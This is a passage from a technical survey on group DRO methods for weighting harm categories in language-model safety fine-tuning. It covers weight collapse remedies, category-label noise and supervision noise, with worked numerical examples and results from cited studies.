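| 8B | 78.61 / 66.52 | 76.94 / 64.31 | 79.77 / 66.80 |
| 3B | 78.85 / 64.90 | 76.74 / 63.55 | 79.98 / 66.03 |
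| 1B | 77.86 / 63.21 | 75.91 / 61.86 | 77.78 / 64.45 |

Standard group DRO improved the 70B model slightly but cost the three smaller models an average of 1.91 points of Code F1 and 1.64 points of Sub-code F1. Fodeh and colleagues suggest that smaller models are more sensitive to noisy gradients. STaR-DRO beat standard group DRO at every size. It also beat ordinary fine-tuning except on the 1B model's Code F1, which fell by 0.08 points. (The paper's text reports a gain on all four models.)

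STaR-DRO first replaces each batch loss with a running average:

L_g ← (1 − ρ) L_g + ρ × (the group's loss on this batch).

The constant ρ falls from 0.3 to 0.03 during training, so the average gradually covers a longer period. This reduces sudden jumps in the weights more than slow drift, because each error still enters the total, spread over more updates.

The method then divides L_g by the average for the groups in the batch. The result, a_g, is above 1 for a harder group and below 1 for an easier one. The weight update is

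q_g ← [ q_g^(α−1) + (α − 1) η_q a_g − c ]₊^(1/(α−1)).

The brackets with a plus sign turn negative numbers into zero, and the algorithm chooses c so that the weights sum to one. When α is close to 1, the update behaves like the exponentiated gradient update. Larger values of α make it easier for a weight to reach exactly zero. With α = 2, for example, the update adds η_q a_g to each weight and subtracts the same c from all of them. If η_q is 0.2, weights of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 with a_g values of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 become 0.575, 0.425 and 0. The exponentiated gradient update would give 0.53, 0.43 and 0.04. The experiments used values of α between 1.1 and 1.3.

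Finally, STaR-DRO converts the weights into bounded multipliers for the training loss. With k groups, the multiplier is

m_g = 1 + (U − 1) × e_g^γ, where e_g = max( 0, (k q_g − 1) / (k − 1) ).

A group at or below the uniform weight 1/k has a multiplier of 1, and no multiplier can exceed U. With nine groups, U = 15 and γ = 0.75, a weight of 0.246 gives a multiplier of 4.4. Easier groups still lose some influence, because the final loss is divided by the sum of the multipliers.

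The upper bound also limits how much training can focus on the worst group. As with the cap in Prompt-GDRO, a rare group can have the maximum multiplier and still have little total influence, whereas standard group DRO could give it nearly all the influence.

Fodeh and colleagues tested the 3B model with parts of the method removed. The full method improved Code F1 by 1.13 points over ordinary fine-tuning. The gain fell to 0.27 points without the division by the batch average and to 0.07 without the running average. Without bounded multipliers, Code F1 was 0.55 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. These tests didn't replace the sparse update with the ordinary one, so the sparse update's contribution is unknown. Differences of about one point could also be partly due to the choice of the 1,933 test sentences.

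Standard group DRO reduced the same model's average loss across groups from 0.328 to 0.301, even though the model's labels got worse. The loss covers every output token, including punctuation and formatting, so a falling group loss is weak evidence that the method is working, just as a falling preference loss is weak evidence about refusal.

STaR-DRO also doesn't solve the problem of missing groups, because it sets a_g to zero for any group not in the batch. On the 3B model, the two highest final weights, about 0.245 each, belonged to the two most common codes in the dataset. These codes may have been difficult, but the zeros would also favour them. A developer with rare harm categories should use balanced batches or carry forward the last value of a_g.

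### KL regularization toward uniform weights

Another remedy penalizes the adversary for moving away from equal weights. The adversary then maximizes

Σ q_g L_g − κ × KL(q ‖ uniform),

where κ is the strength of the penalty. For fixed losses, the best weights are proportional to exp(L_g / κ). With losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0, the worst category gets a weight of about 0.67 if κ is 0.5 and 0.41 if κ is 2.

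The corresponding update is

q_g ← q_g^(1 − η_q κ) × exp(η_q L_g), followed by rescaling.

The exponent makes the algorithm gradually discount old losses, so a constant loss gap between two categories produces a constant ratio of weights instead of a growing one. Discounting also damps oscillation, because weight built up long ago has little effect on the current weights.

The smoothed objective can be lower than the worst category's loss by as much as κ ln k. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Ball Oracle Acceleration* (2022) uses a similar smooth function and keeps its error below a chosen limit. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 with ten categories requires a κ of about 0.022. At that value, a category whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's gets 100 times its weight, so the weights can still concentrate heavily. At κ = 0.5, it would get only 1.2 times the weight, which is much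 more stable but does little to close the gap between their losses.

The penalty has to be part of the category weight update to have any effect. Johnny and colleagues instead add it to the model's loss and update the category weights by the ordinary exponentiated gradient rule. Because the penalty depends only on the category weights, its gradient with respect to the model's parameters is zero. If their code matches these formulas, the penalty changes neither the category weights nor the model.

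Their results are consistent with this. The average F1 score on the second of their two tasks was 0.804 without the KL penalty and 0.759, 0.787, 0.815 and 0.787 as the penalty's strength increased from 0.1 to 1.0. The best score may therefore be due to chance, and the experiment provides little evidence about KL regularization.

Ramesh and colleagues prevent collapse by basing each task's weight on its recent improvement as well as its reward, so tasks that have stopped improving gain weight. A setting λ controls how much the reward matters relative to improvement. In the nine-task test, raising λ to 1.2 concentrated the gains on the hardest logic puzzles, which improved the worst task but lowered average accuracy. Lower values spread the gains more evenly.

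In safety training, giving more weight to categories with little progress has the drawback of also giving more weight to categories the model cannot improve on, perhaps because their target answers are wrong.

### Caps, floors and slower updates

Capping each category's weight directly prevents collapse. Zhou and colleagues cap each group's weight at its share of the training data divided by a constant. With the constant at 0.2, a group with 1% of the data can have a weight of at most 0.05. The objective then protects only against mixes in which no group is more than five times as common as in training. This gives little protection for a rare harm category that an attacker can request every time. A fixed cap, such as 0.5 for every category, would allow rare categories more weight.

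The cap had little effect on worst-group accuracy in their experiments. On tweets labeled as hateful, abusive, spam or normal, with groups formed by label and dialect, worst-group accuracy averaged 56.8% with the cap and 56.0% with standard group DRO, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Sampling each group equally often gave 55.4%, and minimizing the average loss gave 34.3%.

Sagawa and colleagues had earlier found that an algorithm that picks the worst groups at each step is unstable, but Zhou and colleagues used that kind of algorithm without seeing the problem. They attribute the poor earlier results to averaging losses within each group of a batch, which gave examples from large groups too little weight.

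A floor adds some uniform weight by replacing q_g with (1 − γ)q_g + γ/k. With ten categories and γ = 0.2, every weight stays between 0.02 and 0.82. This is equivalent to the earlier mixture of worst-case and average loss, so a fifth of the objective goes to the average instead of the worst case.

A floor also speeds up recovery if the algorithm stores the adjusted weights. Suppose cybercrime has a loss of 1.0 and self-harm has a loss of 0.4 for 100 updates at a step size of 0.5. Without a floor, the log-ratio of their weights reaches 30. If self-harm's loss then rises to 0.1 above cybercrime's, its weight needs 600 updates to catch up. With the floor, the ratio of the weights can't exceed 41, and self-harm needs about 74 updates.

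CTC-DRO instead makes each increase smaller for a group that already has a large weight. Its update is

q_g ← q_g × exp( η_q L_g / (q_g + s) ), followed by rescaling,

where s is a positive constant. Very large values of s restore ordinary group DRO. As s approaches zero, the weights settle in proportion to the losses, so losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0 lead to weights of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.625. The worst category gets the most weight without taking all of it. But adding the same constant to every loss now matters. If all three losses were higher by 5, the weights would be 0.31, 0.33 and 0.36. A very small s also brings back the danger of dividing by a tiny weight, and the experiments used values of at least 0.1.

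On one set of six languages, the weights under standard group DRO swung between nearly 0 and nearly 1, while CTC-DRO kept them much more even. Japanese, the worst language, still always had one of the two highest weights under CTC-DRO, and its error rate fell from 92.9% with group DRO to 71.5% with CTC-DRO. Removing the smoothing from CTC-DRO raised the worst language's error rate to 194.2%, which is possible because the rate counts extra characters. The version without smoothing was also much worse than standard group DRO, so this comparison overstates CTC-DRO's benefit over standard group DRO.

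The simplest remedy is a smaller step size, but safety fine-tuning is often too short for a very small one to change the weights much. Three passes through 5,000 examples in batches of 32 give about 469 updates. If one category's loss stays 0.2 above another's, a step size of 0.001 makes its weight only 1.1 times the other's by the end, which is practically balanced average-loss training. At 0.01 the ratio is 2.6, and at 0.1 it is almost 12,000, which leads to collapse.

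Fodeh and colleagues recommend reducing the step size in proportion to the number of groups. Their published test of the weight distributions used nine groups, so the evidence for this rule is limited. They also begin reweighting in the second epoch, because early losses mostly reflect what the model has not had time to learn. Starting later gives more reliable weights but leaves fewer updates for the worst category.

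### Stratified batches

A stratified batch contains the same number of examples from every category, so no category loses weight because it is missing from the batch. Larger batches also make the measured losses less noisy. If losses within a category vary by about 0.5, the typical error in its measured loss is 0.5 with one example and 0.25 with four. At four examples per category, 19 categories need 76 examples per weight update. If these don't fit in memory, the developer can process several small batches before updating the weights.

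Stratification keeps the worst-case objective the same, but it leaves few examples in each batch from the category with the highest weight. Suppose a batch has four examples from each of ten categories, and one category has a weight of 0.9. Those four examples determine most of the model update, so it is about as noisy as an update from a batch of five. Stratified batches also repeat examples from small categories more often, which brings the risk of memorization described earlier. They work best with a cap or another limit on the weights.

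### What to log

Developers should record every category weight at each update, since an average over the run can hide large swings. A useful summary is the effective number of categories,

exp( −Σ q_g ln q_g ),

which equals k when the weights are equal and 1 when one category has everything. In the three-category example from the second section, it falls from 3 to 1.3 after ten updates. Fodeh and colleagues consider a value of about 6.4 out of nine balanced. With overly aggressive settings, two of their nine groups held more than 94% of the weight. With overly cautious ones, every weight stayed between 0.093 and 0.113, and the method hardly differed from average-loss training.

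Collapse and oscillation can't be distinguished by the effective number alone, because both bring it close to 1. The log should therefore also record which category has the most weight and how often that changes. In a collapse, the same category has the most weight for hundreds of updates. In an oscillation, the category with the most weight changes regularly, and each category's loss rises while another has the weight. If the weights jump without a matching change in losses on held-out prompts, the likely cause is batch noise.

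Two other records help explain the weights: each category's example count and share of the gradient in every batch, and its failure rate on held-out prompts. In GRPO, a category's share of the examples can differ a lot from its share of the gradient, because some prompts give no training signal. If a category keeps a high weight while its failure rate stays flat, the developer should inspect its data before increasing the weight further.

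No safety study appears to have published the weights of harm categories over a training run. The available plots come from speech recognition, reasoning tasks and survey answers, so it is still unknown how often the weights swing or collapse in safety fine-tuning.

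## What happens when examples carry the wrong category label?

Group DRO measures each category's loss on the examples that carry its label, so a mislabeled example counts toward the wrong category's loss and gets the wrong weight. This category-label noise can lead group DRO to favor the wrong category even when the category weights are stable. A mislabeled example may still have a good target answer. The noise doesn't affect average-loss training, which ignores category labels, but group DRO and balanced sampling both depend on them.

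No published study appears to have trained a language model with group DRO on deliberately mislabeled harm categories. In the nearest test, swapping 10% of the examples between VAA's two groups made little difference. Most of the agreement figures below come from harm categories, while the remedies come from image, text and tabular tasks.

### Where the errors come from

Many requests belong to several categories. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a question about hacking a government database to steal classified information carries labels for both cybercrime and endangering national security. Ji and colleagues also let annotators leave out a category if its harm is much less serious than the others in the same example. Two careful annotators can therefore assign different categories without either misreading the prompt.

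Merging datasets adds more errors. Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) built *SalamahBench*, an Arabic benchmark of 8,270 harmful prompts, from existing datasets with incompatible taxonomies. One source scored each prompt on several kinds of harm, and they kept only the highest-scoring one. Another had 14 categories, and they put the ten with no counterpart in the new taxonomy into a group called "Others", along with prompts whose category a human reviewer had rejected. A developer who treated "Others" as a category in group DRO would be training on a mixture that might have a high loss for many unrelated reasons.

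Automatic classifiers are the cheapest source of labels, and how developers combine their outputs affects how many labels are wrong. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training safety classifiers, used three language models to label responses and kept every harm category that any of them named. If each model independently added a wrong category to 5% of responses, about 14% of responses would get at least one. Requiring two models to name the same category would cut that to about 0.7% or less, but would miss more of the correct categories.

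Agent tasks are harder to label because the harm may appear only midway. In the earlier survey file example, the request looks harmless until the agent opens the file and finds home addresses, so a classifier that reads only the request won't assign the task to the privacy category. Labeling runs by the harm they caused is worse, because an agent that removes the addresses causes no harm and its run gets no label. The privacy category would then contain only failures, so its failure rate would stay at 100% however much the agent improved. Developers should label each task before the agent runs, taking any hidden hazard into account.

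*EMBGuard* (2026), a study of safety filters for robots and other physical agents, tested GPT-4o as a judge of whether a model had identified the right hazard. Its verdicts closely matched those of human annotators on 100 scenarios, but it sometimes relied more on the object than on the kind of hazard. It classed a tea towel across a microwave door and a sponge inside the door as different hazards, although people saw both as objects obstructing the door. The study did not test harms that emerge during a run.

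### How often do people and classifiers agree?

It is much easier to tell that something is unsafe than to identify the kind of harm. Ji and colleagues trained a classifier that was 93% accurate at separating safe from unsafe, but it matched the full set of annotated categories only 71.3% of the time. The 71.3% is a strict measure, since a prediction with two of three categories right counts as wrong.

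In *AICompanionBench* (2026), a human annotator and language models sorted conversations with AI companions into nine categories. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.59, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotator could see the models' predictions when revising the labels, so the final labels are not an independent check on the models.

High agreement can come from leaving out the difficult cases. *LionGuard* (2024), a moderation classifier, reports over 90% agreement between people and language models in every harm category, but counts only texts on which the people were unanimous and the models were too. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a language model sorted Reddit posts about AI harms into 59 categories, and 89.2% of its labels were correct in a sample of 60 posts. The two researchers who checked the sample agreed only 71.7% of the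 time on whether all, some or none of a post's labels were right. The 89.2% also excludes any categories the model failed to assign.

An overall measure of label quality can hide large differences between categories. *Harmful YouTube Video Detection* (2024) found that trained coders agreed more on categories with clear visual signs, such as sexual harm, than on others. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that most common agreement measures assume every item has exactly one label. Measuring agreement separately for each category, as the YouTube study did, avoids this problem. For group DRO, developers need to know what share of each category's true examples the labels miss, and what share of the examples labeled with that category belong elsewhere.

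### How mixing hides the worst category

Suppose a classifier labels a dataset of 100 self-harm examples and 5,000 fraud examples. It labels all the self-harm examples correctly but mislabels 2% of the fraud examples as self-harm. The classifier is 98% accurate overall, but half of the 200 examples it labels as self-harm are about fraud.

If the model's true loss is 1.0 on self-harm and 0.2 on fraud, the measured loss on self-harm is

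(100 × 1.0 + 100 × 0.2) / 200 = 0.6.

A correctly labeled cybercrime category with a loss of 0.7 now looks worse than self-harm, so group DRO puts most of its weight on cybercrime. Self-harm gets the most weight only when the cybercrime loss drops below 0.6, and even then, half of the examples that get the extra weight are about fraud. Training can also appear to succeed too early. If it ends with a measured loss of 0.4 in both categories, and the mislabeled fraud examples have a loss of 0.1, the true loss on self-harm is still 0.7.

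The same number of errors barely changes the measured loss of a common category. If the 5,000 fraud examples had a loss of 1.0, and 100 examples from other categories with a loss of 0.2 were mislabeled as fraud, the measured loss would be 0.98. Labeling errors from even a good classifier can do the most damage in rare categories, which are also where group DRO can help most.

Mislabeling can also remove true members from a category. If the classifier labels ten self-harm examples as fraud, they raise fraud's measured loss by less than 0.002 and receive fraud's weight, which may be close to zero.

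Mislabeled test prompts hide failures in the same way. If a model fails on 30% of self-harm prompts and 2% of fraud prompts, a self-harm test set in which half the prompts are actually about fraud shows a failure rate of 16%. Using the same classifier to label the training and test data could therefore make a category where the model often fails look safe throughout development. Test categories are small enough for people to check the labels by hand.

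### Random and systematic errors

Random labeling errors make categories look more alike. If three equally large categories have losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0, and 20% of the examples in each are mislabeled at random as the other two, the measured losses become 0.30, 0.44 and 0.86. The worst category is still the worst, but its weight will grow more slowly. When categories differ in size, as in the self-harm example, even random errors can change which one looks worst.

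Systematic labeling errors can hide a failure completely, and collecting more data doesn't help. Suppose 800 of 1,000 cybercrime prompts are plainly worded, with an average loss of 0.3, and 200 are disguised as fiction, with an average loss of 1.5. The true average loss on cybercrime is 0.54. A classifier misled by the disguise might put all 200 into a fraud category that has 5,000 other examples and an average loss of 0.2. Every example left in cybercrime is correctly labeled, but the measured loss there falls to 0.30, while fraud's rises only to 0.25. The prompts on which the model does worst are now in the category with the lower measured loss. This kind of error is plausible because the features that mislead a classifier may also mislead the model being trained.

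Some systematic labeling errors have little effect. If a classifier often confuses economic crime with white-collar crime, but the model has a similar loss on both, each category's measured loss barely changes.

### A bound on the damage

In *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers that must satisfy a constraint in every group, such as a minimum rate of correct positive predictions. They asked how badly a classifier that satisfies the constraint in the noisy groups could violate it in the true groups.

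Their answer uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If the distance between the true and noisy versions of group g is at most γ_g, then the violation in the true group is at most γ_g, provided that the measured quantity varies by no more than 1 between examples. Failure rates meet this condition. For harm categories, the result becomes

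true failure rate in g ≤ measured failure rate in g + γ_g.

The true rate can exceed the measured rate by at most γ_g, so a measured rate of 5% with γ_g = 0.1 guarantees only that the true rate is at most 15%. This bound holds whether the labeling errors are random or systematic. It also applies to a worst-category objective, because the true worst rate can exceed the measured worst rate by at most the largest γ_g. The bound grows with the range of the loss, so it can be much looser for cross-entropy and DPO losses, which can vary by much more than 1.

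Developers rarely know the distance, so Wang and colleagues show how to bound it with the share of true group members that carry the wrong label. This bound assumes that label noise leaves the group's size unchanged, but the self-harm category grew from 100 examples to 200. None of its true members has the wrong label, so the formula would give γ_g = 0, implying that the measured rate is correct, even though the actual distance can be as high as 0.5.

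A version without the size assumption takes the larger of the share of true members that the labels miss and the share of labeled members that belong elsewhere. In the example these shares are 0 and 0.5. A reviewer could estimate the second share to within about ten percentage points by checking 100 randomly chosen examples from the labeled category. The first share takes much more work to estimate when the missing examples are scattered through a large category. If ten self-harm prompts are among 5,000 about fraud, a reviewer would read about 500 prompts for each one found.

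### Two remedies from Wang and colleagues

The first remedy is to satisfy the constraint for every distribution within distance γ_g of the noisy group. One of these must be the true group, so the constraint holds for it too, but this requirement can be too strict. An adversary who may shift 10% of a category's probability onto prompts that get unsafe answers can raise the category's failure rate by 10 percentage points. If the failure rate is limited to 5%, the model can meet the constraint only by answering every prompt in the dataset safely.

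The second remedy needs a small additional dataset with both the noisy and the true labels. The developer uses it to estimate the probability that an example with a given noisy label belongs to each true group. The method then considers every assignment of examples to groups that is consistent with those estimates, and trains against the one that makes the constraint hardest to satisfy, without deciding which examples are mislabeled.

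For example, the model might fail on 40 of the 200 prompts labeled self-harm, a rate of 20%. If only half of those prompts are really about self-harm, all 40 failures could be among those 100, so the true rate could be 40%. The first remedy, with γ_g = 0.5, would have to allow for a rate of 70%. The second remedy is less pessimistic because it uses more information, and it still covers the case where labeling errors and unsafe answers are correlated.

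Wang and colleagues tested both remedies on census data, where the classifier predicts income, and on credit data, where it predicts default. Each dataset had three groups, by race or education, and they moved 10% to 50% of the examples to another group at random. Ordinary training with the noisy groups violated the constraints in the true groups more as the noise increased. Both remedies satisfied the constraints on average at every noise level but made more prediction errors, the first generally more than the second. With correct group labels, the constraints raised the error rate on the census data only from 14.47% to 14.59%.

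Harm labels fit this framework only partly, because it assumes that every example has one true group, while annotators disagree about harm categories and many prompts belong to several. Estimating the noise also requires a trusted set of labels, and a kappa of 0.59 suggests that a single annotator could not provide one. The convergence proof for the second remedy covers an idealized algorithm that can be too slow to run, and the faster version has no such guarantee. The bound is still useful as an audit. If a developer finds that 30% of a category's examples belong elsewhere, the category's measured failure rate could be wrong by as much as 30 percentage points.

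### Soft membership

Instead of choosing one category per example, a developer can use the classifier's probabilities. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, let each example count toward each group in proportion to its estimated probability of belonging there. If Q_ig is that probability for example i and group g, the group's loss is

L_g = Σ Q_ig ℓ_i / Σ Q_ig,

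plus the adjustment C/√n_g from the second section, with the sum of the probabilities in place of n_g. They train the group classifier on a small set of examples with known groups, then use it to label the rest.

The table shows worst-group accuracy, in percent, for the two image tasks introduced earlier. The first two rows use the same group classifier, so comparing them isolates the effect of soft membership.

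| Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable group | 88.0 | 88.6 |
| Soft membership | 91.0 | 90.0 |
| Human labels | 90.7 | 88.7 |

On CivilComments, the dataset of toxic comments, soft membership reached 73.6%, compared with 69.1% for group DRO with human labels. On MultiNLI the figures were 78.9% and 77.5%, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. SSA, an earlier method that runs group DRO on predicted group labels, reached 69.9% on CivilComments and 76.6% on MultiNLI. But SSA trains its group classifier differently, so, unlike the image results, the text results don't isolate the effect of soft membership.

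Soft membership can fix the self-harm example if the classifier's probabilities are good. If it gives the true self-harm prompts a probability of 0.9 and the mislabeled fraud prompts 0.6, the measured loss on self-harm rises from 0.60 to 0.68, still below cybercrime's 0.7. If the fraud prompts get 0.3 instead, the loss rises to 0.80 and self-harm becomes the target. But small probabilities on a large category add up. If each of the other 4,900 fraud prompts has a 1% probability of being about self-harm, together they count as 49 examples, and the measured loss falls from 0.80 to 0.63. Setting very small probabilities to zero would prevent this, but it could also drop true self-harm prompts that the classifier scored very low.

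Probabilities that sum to one are also wrong for a prompt that belongs to several categories, because they divide the prompt among them. The bribery prompt from the first section belongs fully to all three of its categories, not one-third to each. It can count fully toward each category's loss because the worst-category objective allows categories to overlap. Its total influence is then the sum of its shares in the three weighted losses. Developers should give a prompt full membership in every category that applies and use fractions only when they are uncertain about a label.

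### Groups found by clustering

Without category labels, a developer can try to find the groups from the model's internal features. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) does this with a method called GEORGE, first released in 2020. GEORGE trains an ordinary classifier, clusters the features of the examples in each class, and then trains a second classifier with group DRO on the clusters. The idea is that if a model does much worse on one subclass than another, its features must separate the two at least partly.

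GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA. Group DRO with the true groups reached 89.3% on CelebA. GEORGE fell short of this because its clusters mixed the groups. The cluster that best matched blond men contained about 88% of them, but they made up only about 14% of the cluster. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered features from a separate pretrained image model, that share rose to 93%, and worst-group accuracy reached 87.3%. However, these features did worse than GEORGE's own on the other datasets.

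Standard clustering methods often missed small groups, which are often the ones where the model performs poorly. Using too many clusters produced spurious groups and made the worst-group estimates unstable, so GEORGE splits the data into many small clusters and then filters them. Even so, accuracy on the worst cluster can overstate accuracy on the worst true group. On CelebA, the ordinary classifier was 95.7% accurate overall, 56.7% on the worst cluster and 40.3% on the worst true group.

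Clusters of harmful prompts might follow language, length or jailbreak format instead of the kind of harm. Such clusters could still expose a real weakness, but they wouldn't support a claim about harm categories such as cybercrime or self-harm.

Newer work on language models also infers groups, though not harm categories. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* groups problems by the model's success rate on them. It moves a problem to another group only when that rate crosses the boundary by a set margin, so that chance results don't move it back and forth. *RobustDebias* (2026) groups sentences by their wording, so a sentence with religious terms belongs to the religion group. A similar rule for harm categories would take few resources, but it would miss disguised requests, which is the systematic error described above.

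*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes versions of DPO that infer hidden groups of people from their preferences, and it warns that comparisons between two answers may not contain enough information to separate the groups. The problem would be worse for harm categories, because the safe answer is preferred in both a fraud pair and a cybercrime pair. The category can't be inferred from the preference, so any information about it has to come from the text.

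### Coarse and fine categories

Merging categories removes labeling errors between them. *HarmPot* (2024), which rates how likely social media posts are to cause offline harm, merged overlapping categories such as race, ethnicity and nationality, added some new ones and clarified its instructions. Agreement on the ratings rose from 0.25 to 0.53, but because the changes were made together, the effect of merging alone is unknown. Ji and colleagues describe a trade-off between how finely categories divide harms and how distinct they are.

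Merging two categories can hide a weak one more thoroughly than label noise does. Suppose 300 white-collar crime examples have an average loss of 0.9 and 2,700 economic crime examples have an average loss of 0.3. The merged category has a loss of 0.36. If the developer keeps them separate and the classifier mislabels 10% of the economic crimes as white-collar, nearly half the examples labeled white-collar are economic crimes, but the category's measured loss is still 0.62, so noisy labels are better than merging here.

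Sohoni and colleagues found a similar hidden weakness in a skin cancer dataset. Nearly half of the benign images contained a colored patch, which made them easy to classify. The model scored 0.957 out of 1 overall, but 0.875 when the benign images were limited to those that had needed a biopsy.

Finer categories are easier to confuse with one another, so they need more accurate labels. A reasonable compromise is to merge two categories only if annotators often confuse them and the model has similar failure rates on hand-checked examples of each. If the rates differ, a second labeling step can focus on telling the two categories apart. Abdelnasser and colleagues used such a step for sexual content, where language model judges first assigned prompts to one broad category, then used more specific instructions to separate sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation and other sexual content.

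## What happens when one category's training signal is itself wrong?

An example can have the right category label but the wrong training signal. An annotator may have marked the harmful answer as better, or a judge may have scored a safe answer as unsafe. Unlike category-label noise, this supervision noise also harms average-loss training. Group DRO can make the problem worse because these errors keep a category's loss high, and it gives more weight to categories with high loss.

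No published study appears to have used group DRO to train a model on a harm category whose answers or preferences were deliberately corrupted. The evidence below comes instead from synthetic, image, medical, income and general preference data.

### The lowest loss that noisy labels allow

Suppose random errors flip a fifth of the preference labels in the self-harm category, and nothing in the text reveals which ones. If the model favors the safe answer by a margin M = βh on every pair, the average DPO loss is

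0.8 log(1 + e^(−M)) + 0.2 log(1 + e^M).

The loss is lowest, at about 0.50, when M = log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. A larger margin increases the loss on the flipped pairs so much that the overall loss rises, reaching 0.65 at M = 3. With clean labels, the loss would be 0.05 at M = 3 and would approach zero as the margin grew.

The same limit applies to any model trained on log loss. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* notes that the expected loss cannot fall below the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the label that remains once the input is known.

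| Share of labels flipped | Lowest possible loss | Margin at that loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | No limit |
| 5% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 2.2 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| 30% | 0.61 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0 |

Suppose cybercrime has clean labels but few examples. Its loss is 0.45 and could fall to 0.05 with more training, while self-harm is stuck at 0.50. Group DRO gives self-harm the larger weight and keeps increasing that weight, because the update depends on the current loss, not on how far that loss can fall.

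When self-harm reaches its lowest loss, its average gradient is zero, so the extra weight group DRO gives it achieves nothing. A clean category needs a margin of only 0.43 to bring its loss down to 0.50 and stop counting as the worst, so group DRO can leave the other categories barely trained.

Label errors put a lower limit on a category's loss only when they are unpredictable. If a judge always marks harmful answers as safe when they are framed as fiction, the model can learn that rule and bring the loss close to zero. Group DRO then moves weight away from the category, even though the model has learned to comply with harmful requests framed as fiction. Memorization can also hide unpredictable errors, because after enough passes through the data the model can fit the flipped labels one by one.

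The limit is harder to notice in supervised fine-tuning. If a fifth of a category's target answers comply with the request, the uncertainty about whether to comply adds about 0.50 to the loss on a whole answer. For a 100-token answer, that is 0.005 per token, which ordinary differences in wording between categories would easily hide.

### An early demonstration

In *Focus on the Common Good*, Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021) showed the problem by training a linear classifier on two features. The correct label depended on whether the sum of the features was positive. Two groups had 450 training examples each and a third had 100. In one of the large groups, they flipped 20% of the training labels but left the test labels correct.

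The noisy group always had the highest training loss, so group DRO trained almost entirely on that group. All three groups followed the same rule, so the 550 clean examples that group DRO barely used would have been enough to teach it. Averaged over six seeds, worst-group test loss was 0.35 with group DRO and 0.25 with the method that Piratla and colleagues proposed. In a similar test with images of handwritten digits and a ResNet-18 network, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with group DRO and 88.8% with their method.

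The comparison for the linear model leaves out average-loss training, which may have done just as well as the new method there. The experiment is also old, and its setting is very different from language models. But the mechanism requires only a group whose loss cannot fall as far as the other groups' losses.

### Common Gradient Descent

The alternative from Piratla and colleagues, Common Gradient Descent (CGD), favors the group whose gradient step would most reduce the total loss over all groups. Each group's weight is multiplied by exp(η_q × S_i) and then rescaled, where

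S_i = Σ_j √(L_i L_j) × cos(g_i, g_j).

Here g_i is the gradient for group i, and the cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and negative when they conflict. The sum includes group i's own term, L_i. If the groups' gradients are all unrelated, only that term remains and the update is the same as in group DRO.

CGD probably avoids the noisy group because, once the model is fairly confident, clean examples push it toward more confidence while the noisy group pushes it toward less. The cosines between their gradients then turn negative, which lowers the noisy group's score.

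The same rule can underweight an isolated harm category. Suppose nine categories each have a loss of 0.3 and their gradients have cosines of 0.5 with one another, so each has a score of 0.3 + 8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.5. A tenth category has a loss of 0.9, but its gradient has a cosine of 0 with the others, so its score is only 0.9. It loses weight even though its loss is three times as high, and it would need a loss above 1.5 to gain weight relative to the others.

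Self-harm might be isolated in this way if it calls for a supportive conversation while most other categories call for a refusal, but nobody appears to have measured this. Chen, Hao and colleagues found similar gradients across harmful prompts, which suggests that many categories would benefit from training on one another under CGD.

The convergence proof for CGD concerns the average of the group losses, not the largest one. In practice, CGD had higher worst-group accuracy than group DRO on Waterbirds and CelebA, but not on the two text tasks. It reached 76.1% on MultiNLI and 69.1% on CivilComments, compared with 76.6% and 70.0% for group DRO. Both of these differences are within the variation between runs.

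### Counting only the loss that can fall

A more direct remedy is to subtract from each category's loss the lowest value it can reach, as suggested earlier for benign prompts, and weight the categories by the remainder, their reducible loss. In the example above, the reducible loss is zero for self-harm and 0.40 for cybercrime.

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) illustrates the difference with two groups of numbers. In the first group every number is 0.1, and in the second each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model must make the same guess, either 0.3 or 0.6, for both groups. The table gives the average squared error.

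| Guess | Error on the constant group | Error on the random group | Largest error | Largest reducible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Group DRO gives 0.6, which makes the constant group much worse to improve the random group by 0.03. Minimizing the largest reducible error gives 0.3. But Agarwal and Zhang construct a case in which subtraction gives an arguably worse result, with a loss of 0.9 instead of 0.4 on one group to avoid a tiny increase on the other.

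Developers have to estimate the lowest loss. If they train a reference model on the self-harm pairs and measure its loss on the same pairs, the model may have memorized the flipped labels, which would make the estimate misleadingly close to zero. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* therefore measures the reference loss on held-out data. For each group, it trains on some of the examples, tests on the rest and rotates the split. It then lowers the reference loss by a margin for sampling error, so that a noisy estimate is less likely to hide a real problem. With 19 harm categories and five splits, this would take at least 95 short training runs.

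On synthetic data with known minimum losses, subtraction reduced the worst group's reducible loss from 0.51 with group DRO to 0.39 in one setting, and from 0.27 to 0.12 in another. The groups differed in how much information they contained rather than in label errors, but both limit how low the loss can go.

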